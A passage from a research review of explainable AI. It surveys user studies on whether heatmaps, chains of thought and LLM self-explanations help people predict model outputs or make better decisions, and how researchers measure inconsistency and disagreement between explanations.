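Participants studied five images with the model's classifications, then predicted how it would classify seven new ones. They did this three times and could look back at the practice images. Some saw only the images and classifications. Others also saw heatmaps showing one of six kinds of feature attribution for the practice images. A control group instead saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in each image, which did not depend on the model. Each person was in only one group.

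This table averages each group's accuracy over the three rounds:

| Task | No explanation | Irrelevant map | Six kinds of heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% to 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 79.6% to 85.0% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% to 60.0% |

The best heatmap for huskies and wolves raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, the largest increase in any of these studies. Three of the six kinds of heatmap helped significantly on that task and three on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped on both. None helped with the foxes, where accuracy was lowest with the kind that had been best for huskies and wolves.

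Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their evidence is mixed, because people shown the irrelevant map did slightly better on the leaves than people shown no explanation.

They also ruled out unfaithfulness as the reason heatmaps failed on the foxes. The fox heatmaps scored about as well on a standard test of faithfulness as those for the other tasks, and on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful kinds were among the least useful. They prefer the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of a picture the model used but not which feature of that part. If snow is highlighted, a person can guess the rule and apply it to the next picture. But both kinds of fox have ears, so a person who sees an ear highlighted still needs to know whether the model used its length, width or colour.

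In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas looked similar in the two classes. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

### Written explanations

A written explanation can state details that a heatmap leaves out, such as that the ears are pointed, but it can also describe something the model never saw. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written explanations help people notice what a system cannot do. The researchers removed the colour from some of the pictures they gave to visual question answering models, but showed participants every picture in colour. All 160 participants saw the question and the model's answer, and half also saw the model's explanation. After each picture, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed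 that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall.

The researchers used only pictures that the models got right with colour and wrong without it, so the missing colour probably caused the mistakes. They hoped the explanations would make it easier to see that the models lacked colour information. But one model, given a grey picture, answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had probably guessed the green from the trees, but a reader would reasonably conclude that it could see colours.

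Explanations raised people's opinion of the systems that had no access to colour. The average rating for recognising colours rose from about 1.7 without explanations to 2.2 with them, and for overall competence from 1.7 to 2.0. The rating for recognising shapes also rose, from 2.2 to 2.8, but that increase may have been justified, since the researchers had removed only colour.

"Illusion of competence" seems a strong term for ratings that stayed near the bottom of the scale. Each participant also judged a mixture of systems, some with colour and some without, one picture at a time, so they had little chance to learn any one system's limits. Participants didn't predict any answers, but someone who wrongly believes that a system sees colours will probably mispredict its answers to questions about colour.

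*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested predictions directly. Its 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. In each trial they saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote down how they made the prediction. They did this first without explanations and then with them. Some explanations were chains of thought and others were post-hoc.

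The researchers used seven types of follow-up question. They made four by changing the original question in a set way and had language models write the other three. Each type has 100 judgements per round, so each figure in the table is both the number and the percentage of correct judgements.

| Type of follow-up question | Example of a change | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
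|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | "this animal" is "a large wild tiger" | 76 | 82 | +6 |
| Reversed assumption | Oscars now have the size and weight of bowling pins | 36 | 40 | +4 |
| Replaced word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76 | 80 | +4 |
| Changed quantity or degree | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82 | 84 | +2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58 | 58 | 0 |
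| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| All types | | 430 of 700 | 445 of 700 | +15 |

The rows add up to an increase in accuracy from 61.4% to 63.6%, or 15 more correct predictions. The paper gives the second figure as 63.4%, which would make the gain 14. Either gain is about half a correct prediction per participant.

All of the gain came from the four types that the researchers made by changing the original question, where correct judgements rose from 270 to 286 out of 400. On the types that language models wrote, correct judgements fell from 160 to 159 out of 300. But these differences are too small to show that explanations work better for some types than for others. Even the overall gain could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points if all the judgements were independent.

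Participants' confidence in their predictions rose a lot, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy hardly improved. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice, because the explanations always came in the second round.

In the abstract, the researchers write that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and the language models they tested in the same way. The human results do not fit this claim, because people's accuracy fell for one type of question and did not change for another. In the results section, the researchers call the improvement for people "modest and uneven", which is closer to the data, but they still assume there was an improvement.

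### Which steps of a chain of thought matter?

Many newer language models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and people may read it as a record of how the model reached the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affected later ones. They used chains of thought that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with random variation switched off. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as having affected it.

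Eighty participants, all with university degrees, each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a marked sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the marked sentence would begin after the deletion. They got 29% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Experience with AI, a scientific background, and the time spent on a question each made no difference.

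Agreement between participants was not a sign that they were right. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but the most popular choice was correct for only 40% of those questions. (The abstract gives 42%.)

People scored 37.8% with DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% with Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so people's intuitions about that model's text seem to have misled them. But everyone answered the same 50 questions, so the gap may depend partly on which questions the researchers used for each model.

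One question shows why the task is so hard. The problem was to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. If that earlier sentence was deleted, the model could probably still get the length from the problem itself. When the "step by step" sentence was deleted, the model instead started to plan what to work out first.

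The experiment therefore tests something narrower than whether people can follow the model's reasoning. A deletion can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer, and a fact stated twice will seem not to matter if only one copy is deleted. The participants also did not predict any final answers, so someone could fail this test and still use a chain of thought to predict the model's answer to a similar problem. The results do show that people can't work out what caused what in a chain of thought just by reading it.

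### When an explanation helps

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes four patterns in participants' written notes, which give some idea of what makes an explanation useful for prediction. It gives an example of each pattern but does not report how common each one was. The notes may partly reflect the study's instructions, which told participants to refer to the explanation and gave them sample reasons.

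Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation described a national programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils. From this, a participant worked out how the model would answer when asked whether pupils in the US are guaranteed lunch at school. Without an explanation, participants often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. The heatmaps of huskies and wolves probably helped for the same reason, since people could see that the background mattered and the model used the background in the next picture too.

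Explanations could do little to improve predictions when the follow-up question was nearly the same as the original, because participants already expected the same answer and were usually right. When the follow-up only changed a quantity or degree, for example, they predicted 82% of the answers correctly without an explanation.

Explanations also failed to help when the follow-up changed a condition they did not cover. One participant read an explanation that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed the conditions, the participant could not tell whether the answer would change too. Similarly, the rule about the word "bittersweet" gives a condition under which the verdict is likely to stay the same, but does not show what happens when that condition no longer holds. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would have to separate what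 is enough to produce an output from what is necessary for it.

Some explanations led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one case, the model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant reasonably inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, but the model gave a different answer.

The participant who read about school lunches and the one who read about mail carriers each found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. The model applied the same criterion in only one of the two cases, and neither participant could have known from the explanation whether it would. This may be why explanations raised people's confidence so much more than their accuracy. Having a criterion to apply makes a prediction feel well founded, whether or not the model follows it.

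## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

People usually make better decisions with an AI model's advice than without it, but explaining the advice has improved their decisions very little on average. Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice.

### Knowing the output and knowing whether it is wrong

Someone who uses a model's advice to make a decision needs to know whether the model's answer is wrong. They don't need to predict the answer, because they can already see it. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses this difference with three functions. For a case *X*, *f(X)* is the true answer, *g(X)* is the model's answer, and *z(X)* is the model error, which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

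Simulation experiments test how well people know the model, *g*, but good decisions depend on knowing the true answer, *f*. The doctor who learned which shadows make a program report pneumonia learned more about *g* without learning more about *f*. On a yes-or-no question, someone who knows both *g(X)* and *z(X)* can work out the true answer by keeping the model's answer when *z* is 0 and reversing it when *z* is 1.

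### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help a person and a model together be more accurate than either alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved joint accuracy only when the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the best human-AI team. People in that situation would do best to copy the model, so anything that makes them follow it more often raises their score.

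Bansal and colleagues instead used a model that was about as accurate as people on three datasets. People given the model's advice did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their decisions further. The explanations only made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Explanations can lead a person to accept more of a model's answers while the person's accuracy stays almost the same. In an invented example, a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The person then starts to see convincing explanations and, on a random fifth of the questions, copies the model without thinking.

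| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 92% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 60% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 82 | 81.6 |

Acceptance rises more for wrong answers because the person was already accepting most of the right ones. If the model were right on 95 questions, the same change would raise the person's score from 88 to 89.4. So researchers could conclude that explanations help or that they don't, depending on the model's accuracy, even though the explanations affected the person in the same way.

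*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to reject or advance 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, but the written reasons did not improve decisions further. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

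Lane and colleagues attribute this agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the criteria for judging an innovation. Consistent reasons may therefore make people more compliant without improving their decisions. The researchers also found some evidence that the reasons led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

People may rely too much on AI partly because checking an explanation takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the AI by reading the passage or by studying the summary and explanation. The researcher Vasconcelos says both were equally hard, so it was unsurprising that people just accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos thinks people are more likely to engage with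 an explanation if it is simpler than the task.

### Good and bad heatmaps

If people use explanations to judge advice, a bad explanation should make them trust the advice less. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 crowdworkers who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw a model's guess, and some saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had supposedly influenced that guess.

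There were three kinds of heatmap. The first came from the model that made the guesses, and it mostly highlighted the eyes, facial lines, and the areas around the mouth and nose. The second came from a model that the researchers had trained on photographs altered so that the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face. The third was random and highlighted areas near the edge of the photograph. All three accompanied guesses from the same model, so any difference between the groups would come from the heatmaps.

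| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and its own heatmap | 8.0 |
| The guess and a heatmap from the model trained on altered photographs | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The model's guess made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps made a statistically significant further difference. Another group saw no heatmap, but the researchers presented the model as a character named Pat. That group's average error was also 8.0 years.

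Bad heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust either, even when the model's guess was inaccurate. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the model's. Participants rated even the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones. One participant wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct". People can judge for themselves whether an age suits a face, so they may have had little use for the heatmap.

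The results do not rule out an effect of explanation quality. Chu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of one year, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of 0.4 years. The confidence interval for trust is also consistent with random heatmaps having moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's.

### Explanations written by language models

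A written explanation can give facts and arguments relevant to the decision. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were hard to judge because their writers had tried to fool other people.

People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with relevant passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. The explanation was also quicker to use, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages. But people's accuracy with it depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right:

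| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An argument for each side | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. But no group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of this harm came from the explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants could have scored about 78% by copying them.

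Si and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by having ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that this was false because Neptune has 14, a mistake many readers would notice. In other cases the argument for the wrong side was convincing. ChatGPT supported the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins by simply repeating that he was third, when he was fifth.

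People shown both arguments did much better than those shown ChatGPT's single explanation when that explanation was wrong, but worse when it was right. Weighting their accuracy in the two cases by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 69% overall, lower than the 74% with a single explanation. They may have relied on ChatGPT less because they saw no separate verdict from it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) avoided both problems by showing every group the model's answer and showing one group nothing else. The participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew some of the science but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

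The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, their false trust is 40%.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
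| A post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' own figures, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which contradicts their claim that chains of thought and post-hoc arguments significantly increased it. People who saw a chain of thought accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, which is an improvement. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about 4 percentage points.

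The researchers recommend presenting arguments for and against an answer, because people shown both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 13 or 14 points could easily be due to chance, and the drop in wrong answers accepted was only 7 points. The evidence for two-sided explanations is promising but weak, and Si and colleagues' results suggest that these explanations may also make people reject more right answers.

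Here too, people's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought, even though a different model wrote the argument after the AI had answered. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. They judged 67% correctly when they did not find it helpful, perhaps because poor chains of thought often came with wrong answers.

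A larger experiment found that explanations did not improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, with wording that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

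Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had registered a prediction in advance that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. People followed the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with no explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations did not have a significant effect of this kind, and their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

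Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People's acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The pattern fits the invented example of a person who sometimes copies the model without thinking, and the findings of Bansal and colleagues. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

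### What the combined studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, but its conclusion depends on what each study compares. Suppose people decide correctly 60% of the time on their own, and a model is right 80% of the time. With the model's advice people reach 75%, and with advice and explanations they reach 76%. Explained advice then looks very good compared with no help (+16 points), almost useless compared with advice alone (+1 point), and harmful compared with leaving the decision to the model (−4 points). Three meta-analyses differ in this way:

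| Meta-analysis | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022), 9 articles | Explained advice against advice alone | No significant effect of explanations |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), 74 studies | People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | Worse on average, and explanations did not change this |
| Haag (2026), 27 articles | Explained advice against no help | Moderate improvement (0.52) |
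| Haag (2026), 27 articles | Explained advice against advice alone | Very small improvement (0.09) |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) also reports that explainable AI improved people's performance overall. The improvement probably came from the AI's predictions, since adding explanations to them had no detectable effect.

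*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles, so it could measure smaller effects. The comparison with no help involved 4,589 participants, and the comparison with advice alone involved 7,706. Haag's effect sizes are standardised, which means each is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.52 would be an improvement of about 5 points, and 0.09 would be less than 1 point.

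Even the improvement of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether researchers had assigned participants to groups properly and whether they might have reported results selectively. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

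The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for explanations that show how changing the input would change the output. Haag included only tasks in which people chose between categories and left out experiments in which they predicted the model's output, so these results are about decisions, not simulatability.

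Vaccaro and colleagues set a higher standard, because people with AI had to do better than either the people or the AI alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, report that combinations met this standard on average when people were better than the AI, but not when the AI was better. People with AI can do worse on average than the better of the two and still do much better than people working alone, as in the invented example.

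Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 studies because they suspected that participants had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical study had one session, 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 studies had conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case.

Explanations without such feedback were associated with worse performance than that of people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 on the same standardised scale. Explanations with feedback were associated with better performance, by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that explanations become useful once people can learn which ones tend to accompany right answers. For example, someone might notice that a model is usually wrong when its explanation gives a lot of weight to a borrower's age.

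This is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 of the 370 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment learned the correct answer after every decision, but explanations still didn't make them more accurate. They made only 20 decisions after practice, though, and may have needed more time to learn.

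### What people need to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why explanations add so little to advice. They argue that an explanation cannot reveal a model's errors unless people bring some knowledge of the task. The argument has four steps:

1. Common methods compute an explanation from the model and the input, without using the true answer.
2. The explanation therefore contains no information about the truth beyond what is already in the model and the input.
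3. The model's output is the best answer that anyone could get from the model.
4. Someone who sees this output but knows nothing about the task has no basis for rejecting it, and does best to accept it every time.

Such a person can never do better than the model alone. But if the model's output is hidden, an explanation can help them predict it, because the explanation contains information about the model. By this argument, explanations can improve people's predictions of the model's output without improving their decisions.

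Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary alien who knows no human language and sees a model sort articles by topic. The model highlights "basketball" in an article it classifies as sport. The alien can learn that this string of symbols makes the model choose "sport", and can use this to predict the model's next output. But if the article is really about a city budget and mentions a basketball court in passing, the alien can't tell that the model is wrong.

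A person who reads the article would see the mistake even without the explanation. Explanations should therefore be most useful to people who don't know the answer but have some idea of what should affect it. A judge cannot know whether a defendant will reoffend, but may know that more educated people reoffend less. If an explanation shows that a model predicted reoffending because the defendant was well educated, the judge has a reason to doubt the prediction.

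This works only if the person's beliefs about the task are right. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a useful sign that a review was fake, because the fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels and their writers had few specific details to give. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted will probably think the model has picked an irrelevant word, and may reject a correct verdict.

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested how such beliefs affect agreement with a model. They asked 242 people to use someone's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw predictions from an invented model, with explanations that highlighted one of the two features as more important. For some participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B" to stop them using what they knew about income.

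People agreed with the model 71% of the time when the features had no meaningful names and 54% when they did. The researchers take this as evidence that people rely more on a model when they lack the knowledge to judge it. That is probably true, but the experiment exaggerates the difference. Half of the predictions went against what most people believe about income, so people who could read the labels had many reasons to disagree.

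A better test compared cases with the same predictions but different highlighted features. Among people who believed that education matters more than age, 91% agreed with the model when it highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age. The explanation affected their decisions, but only by 7 points. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show that people's beliefs helped them detect errors.

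The theoretical argument may not apply in cases like this one from Si and colleagues' experiment. Participants saw the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx, New York City. A reader who knew nothing about Hughes could see that these facts supported the claim, and one participant noted that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

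This does not refute the argument, because the third step assumes that a model's explanation contains nothing that could correct its answer, and language models can break that assumption. They may state the right facts and still give the wrong verdict. ChatGPT had also received passages from Wikipedia, so its explanation could include facts that the participants did not have. When participants who saw only ChatGPT's explanation correctly rejected a wrong one, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases).

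## What makes explanations inconsistent?

Researchers use the word "inconsistent" for at least six kinds of conflict. The invented examples in this table all concern models that decide who gets a loan.

| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| Statements within one explanation | The applicant has no debts, and their debts are too high. |
| Explanations from repeated runs on the same input | Asked twice about one refusal, a language model gives low income as the reason the first time and a short credit history the second. |
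| Explanations of similar inputs | Two applicants differ only by $10 in income. The model refuses both, and the explanation is debt for one and age for the other. |
| An explanation and the model's answer to a related question | The model explains that it refuses anyone who owes more than $20,000, then accepts someone who owes $30,000. |
| Different methods' explanations of one decision | LIME gives income as the main reason for a refusal, and a Shapley method gives debt. |
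| Equally accurate models' explanations of one case | Two models refuse the same applicant, one mainly because of income and the other mainly because of debt. |

Not all of these inconsistencies are contradictions, where the two statements cannot both be true. For example, a model that refuses everyone who owes more than $20,000 cannot also accept someone who owes $30,000. But low income and high debt can both count against an applicant, so an explanation that gives only low income and another that gives only high debt may both be true but incomplete.

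The terms also vary. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use "consistency" to mean that identical inputs have identical explanations, and "continuity" to mean that similar inputs have similar ones. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) uses "consistency" for similar inputs. A paper that reports consistent explanations may have tested only one of the six kinds.

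### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers can compare two written explanations by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the cosine similarity of the lists. If the lists are treated as arrows in space, their similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) used this measure on repeated runs. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times, each time in a new conversation. The average similarity between runs was 0.92 for factual questions, such as those about the paper's publication details, but only 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. This suggests that the reasons a model gives vary more from run to run than the facts it gives. However, the model was explaining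 choices in the paper, not its own answers, and two texts can differ without contradicting each other.

Feature attributions need other measures. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between two attributions. Nearly all (24) thought the scores themselves could not be compared, because different methods use different scales. Most looked at which features ranked highest (21), whether each feature counted for or against the output (19), and the order of the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

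Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose that two methods explain the same loan refusal:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (towards refusal) | Income (towards approval) |
| 2 | Debt (towards refusal) | Savings (towards refusal) |
| 3 | Savings (towards refusal) | Age (towards refusal) |
| 4 | Age (towards refusal) | Debt (towards refusal) |
| 5 | Years in job (towards approval) | Years in job (towards approval) |

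The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the overlap between the top *k* features:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k*

If *k* is 3, both lists contain income and savings, so feature agreement is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The other measures give different results for the same two explanations:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top three features that both methods share | 0.67 |
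| Rank agreement | Shared features with the same rank (income) | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same direction (savings) | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same rank and direction (none) | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order, out of all ten pairs | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation | How similar the two complete rankings are | 0.7 |

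The formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features. Here the differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) uses a related measure, Kendall's tau, to compare the self-explanations that a language model gives in response to different prompts. Tau is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In this example, tau would be 0.6.

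None of these measures can detect a conflict between an explanation and a later answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as refusing requests that involve discrimination, which is consistent with its behaviour only if it does refuse them. Simulation precision measures this kind of consistency. If an explanation supports predictions about ten related questions, and seven predictions match the model's answers, the precision is 70%.

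### A search for contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, built a program that searches for contradictions. They tested it on a small neural network that reads a premise and a hypothesis, writes an explanation, and then decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The search had four steps:

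1. The program took an explanation the network had written and produced statements that contradicted it. It did this by deleting "not", or by rewriting the explanation in a pattern typical of a different verdict. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
2. A second network, trained to work backwards, guessed a hypothesis that might lead the first network to write one of these statements about the same premise.
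3. The program gave that hypothesis to the first network and recorded its explanation.
4. If the new explanation matched one of the contradictory statements word for word, the program counted a contradiction.

In one case, the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. The network predicted that "A guy is outside in the snow" followed from this, and gave the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. But it predicted that "The guy is outside" contradicted the premise, and gave the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside. Another explanation contradicted itself: "Two women and a man are three women."

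Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the distinct pairs and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82, so they estimate that about 443 of the 540 were realistic, or 4.5 for every 100 test cases. The search probably missed many other contradictions, because it could detect only those that exactly matched the wording it was set up to find. But people would probably come across contradictions much less often in ordinary use, because the search was designed to produce them. The researchers found none in three separate attempts to search by hand. The network was also far weaker than current language models.

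A contradiction between explanations shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the fault is in the explanations or in the model's decision process. Suppose someone asks a model whether there is an animal in a photograph, and it answers "yes" because there is a dog. Asked whether there is a husky in the same photograph, it answers "no" because there is no dog. Camburu and colleagues point out that both explanations could be faithful to a faulty decision process. The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second.

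Alternatively, the model may have detected the dog both times and answered "no" because the dog was a poodle. Then both decisions are sound, but the second explanation is unfaithful. So a contradiction proves that there is an unfaithful explanation or a faulty decision, but not which.

Camburu and colleagues did not investigate which fault caused the contradictions they found. However, their network derived its verdict from the explanation alone, so its false statement that snowboarding is not done outside led to the wrong verdict. In that case, at least, the decision process seems to have been at fault.

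### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues also measured how much six feature attribution methods disagree with each other, using data on defendants and loan applicants, short news texts, and photographs.

For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so features that ranked high with one method tended to rank low with the other. Feature agreement was higher, but the data had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists shared at least three features. Two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

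The methods agreed less on the news texts than on the data about defendants and loan applicants. The researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words. With photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and a Shapley method had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored whole regions of a picture, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

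Much of this disagreement isn't a contradiction, because the methods answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods which compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. The formula for New York apartments from the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is a simple way to see this. It adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. Suppose an apartment has one bathroom and 540 square feet, and the average apartment has one bathroom and 740 square feet. Three common methods would give these scores:

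| Method | Question it answers | Bathrooms | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much would one more bathroom or square foot add? | $350,000 | $1,000 |
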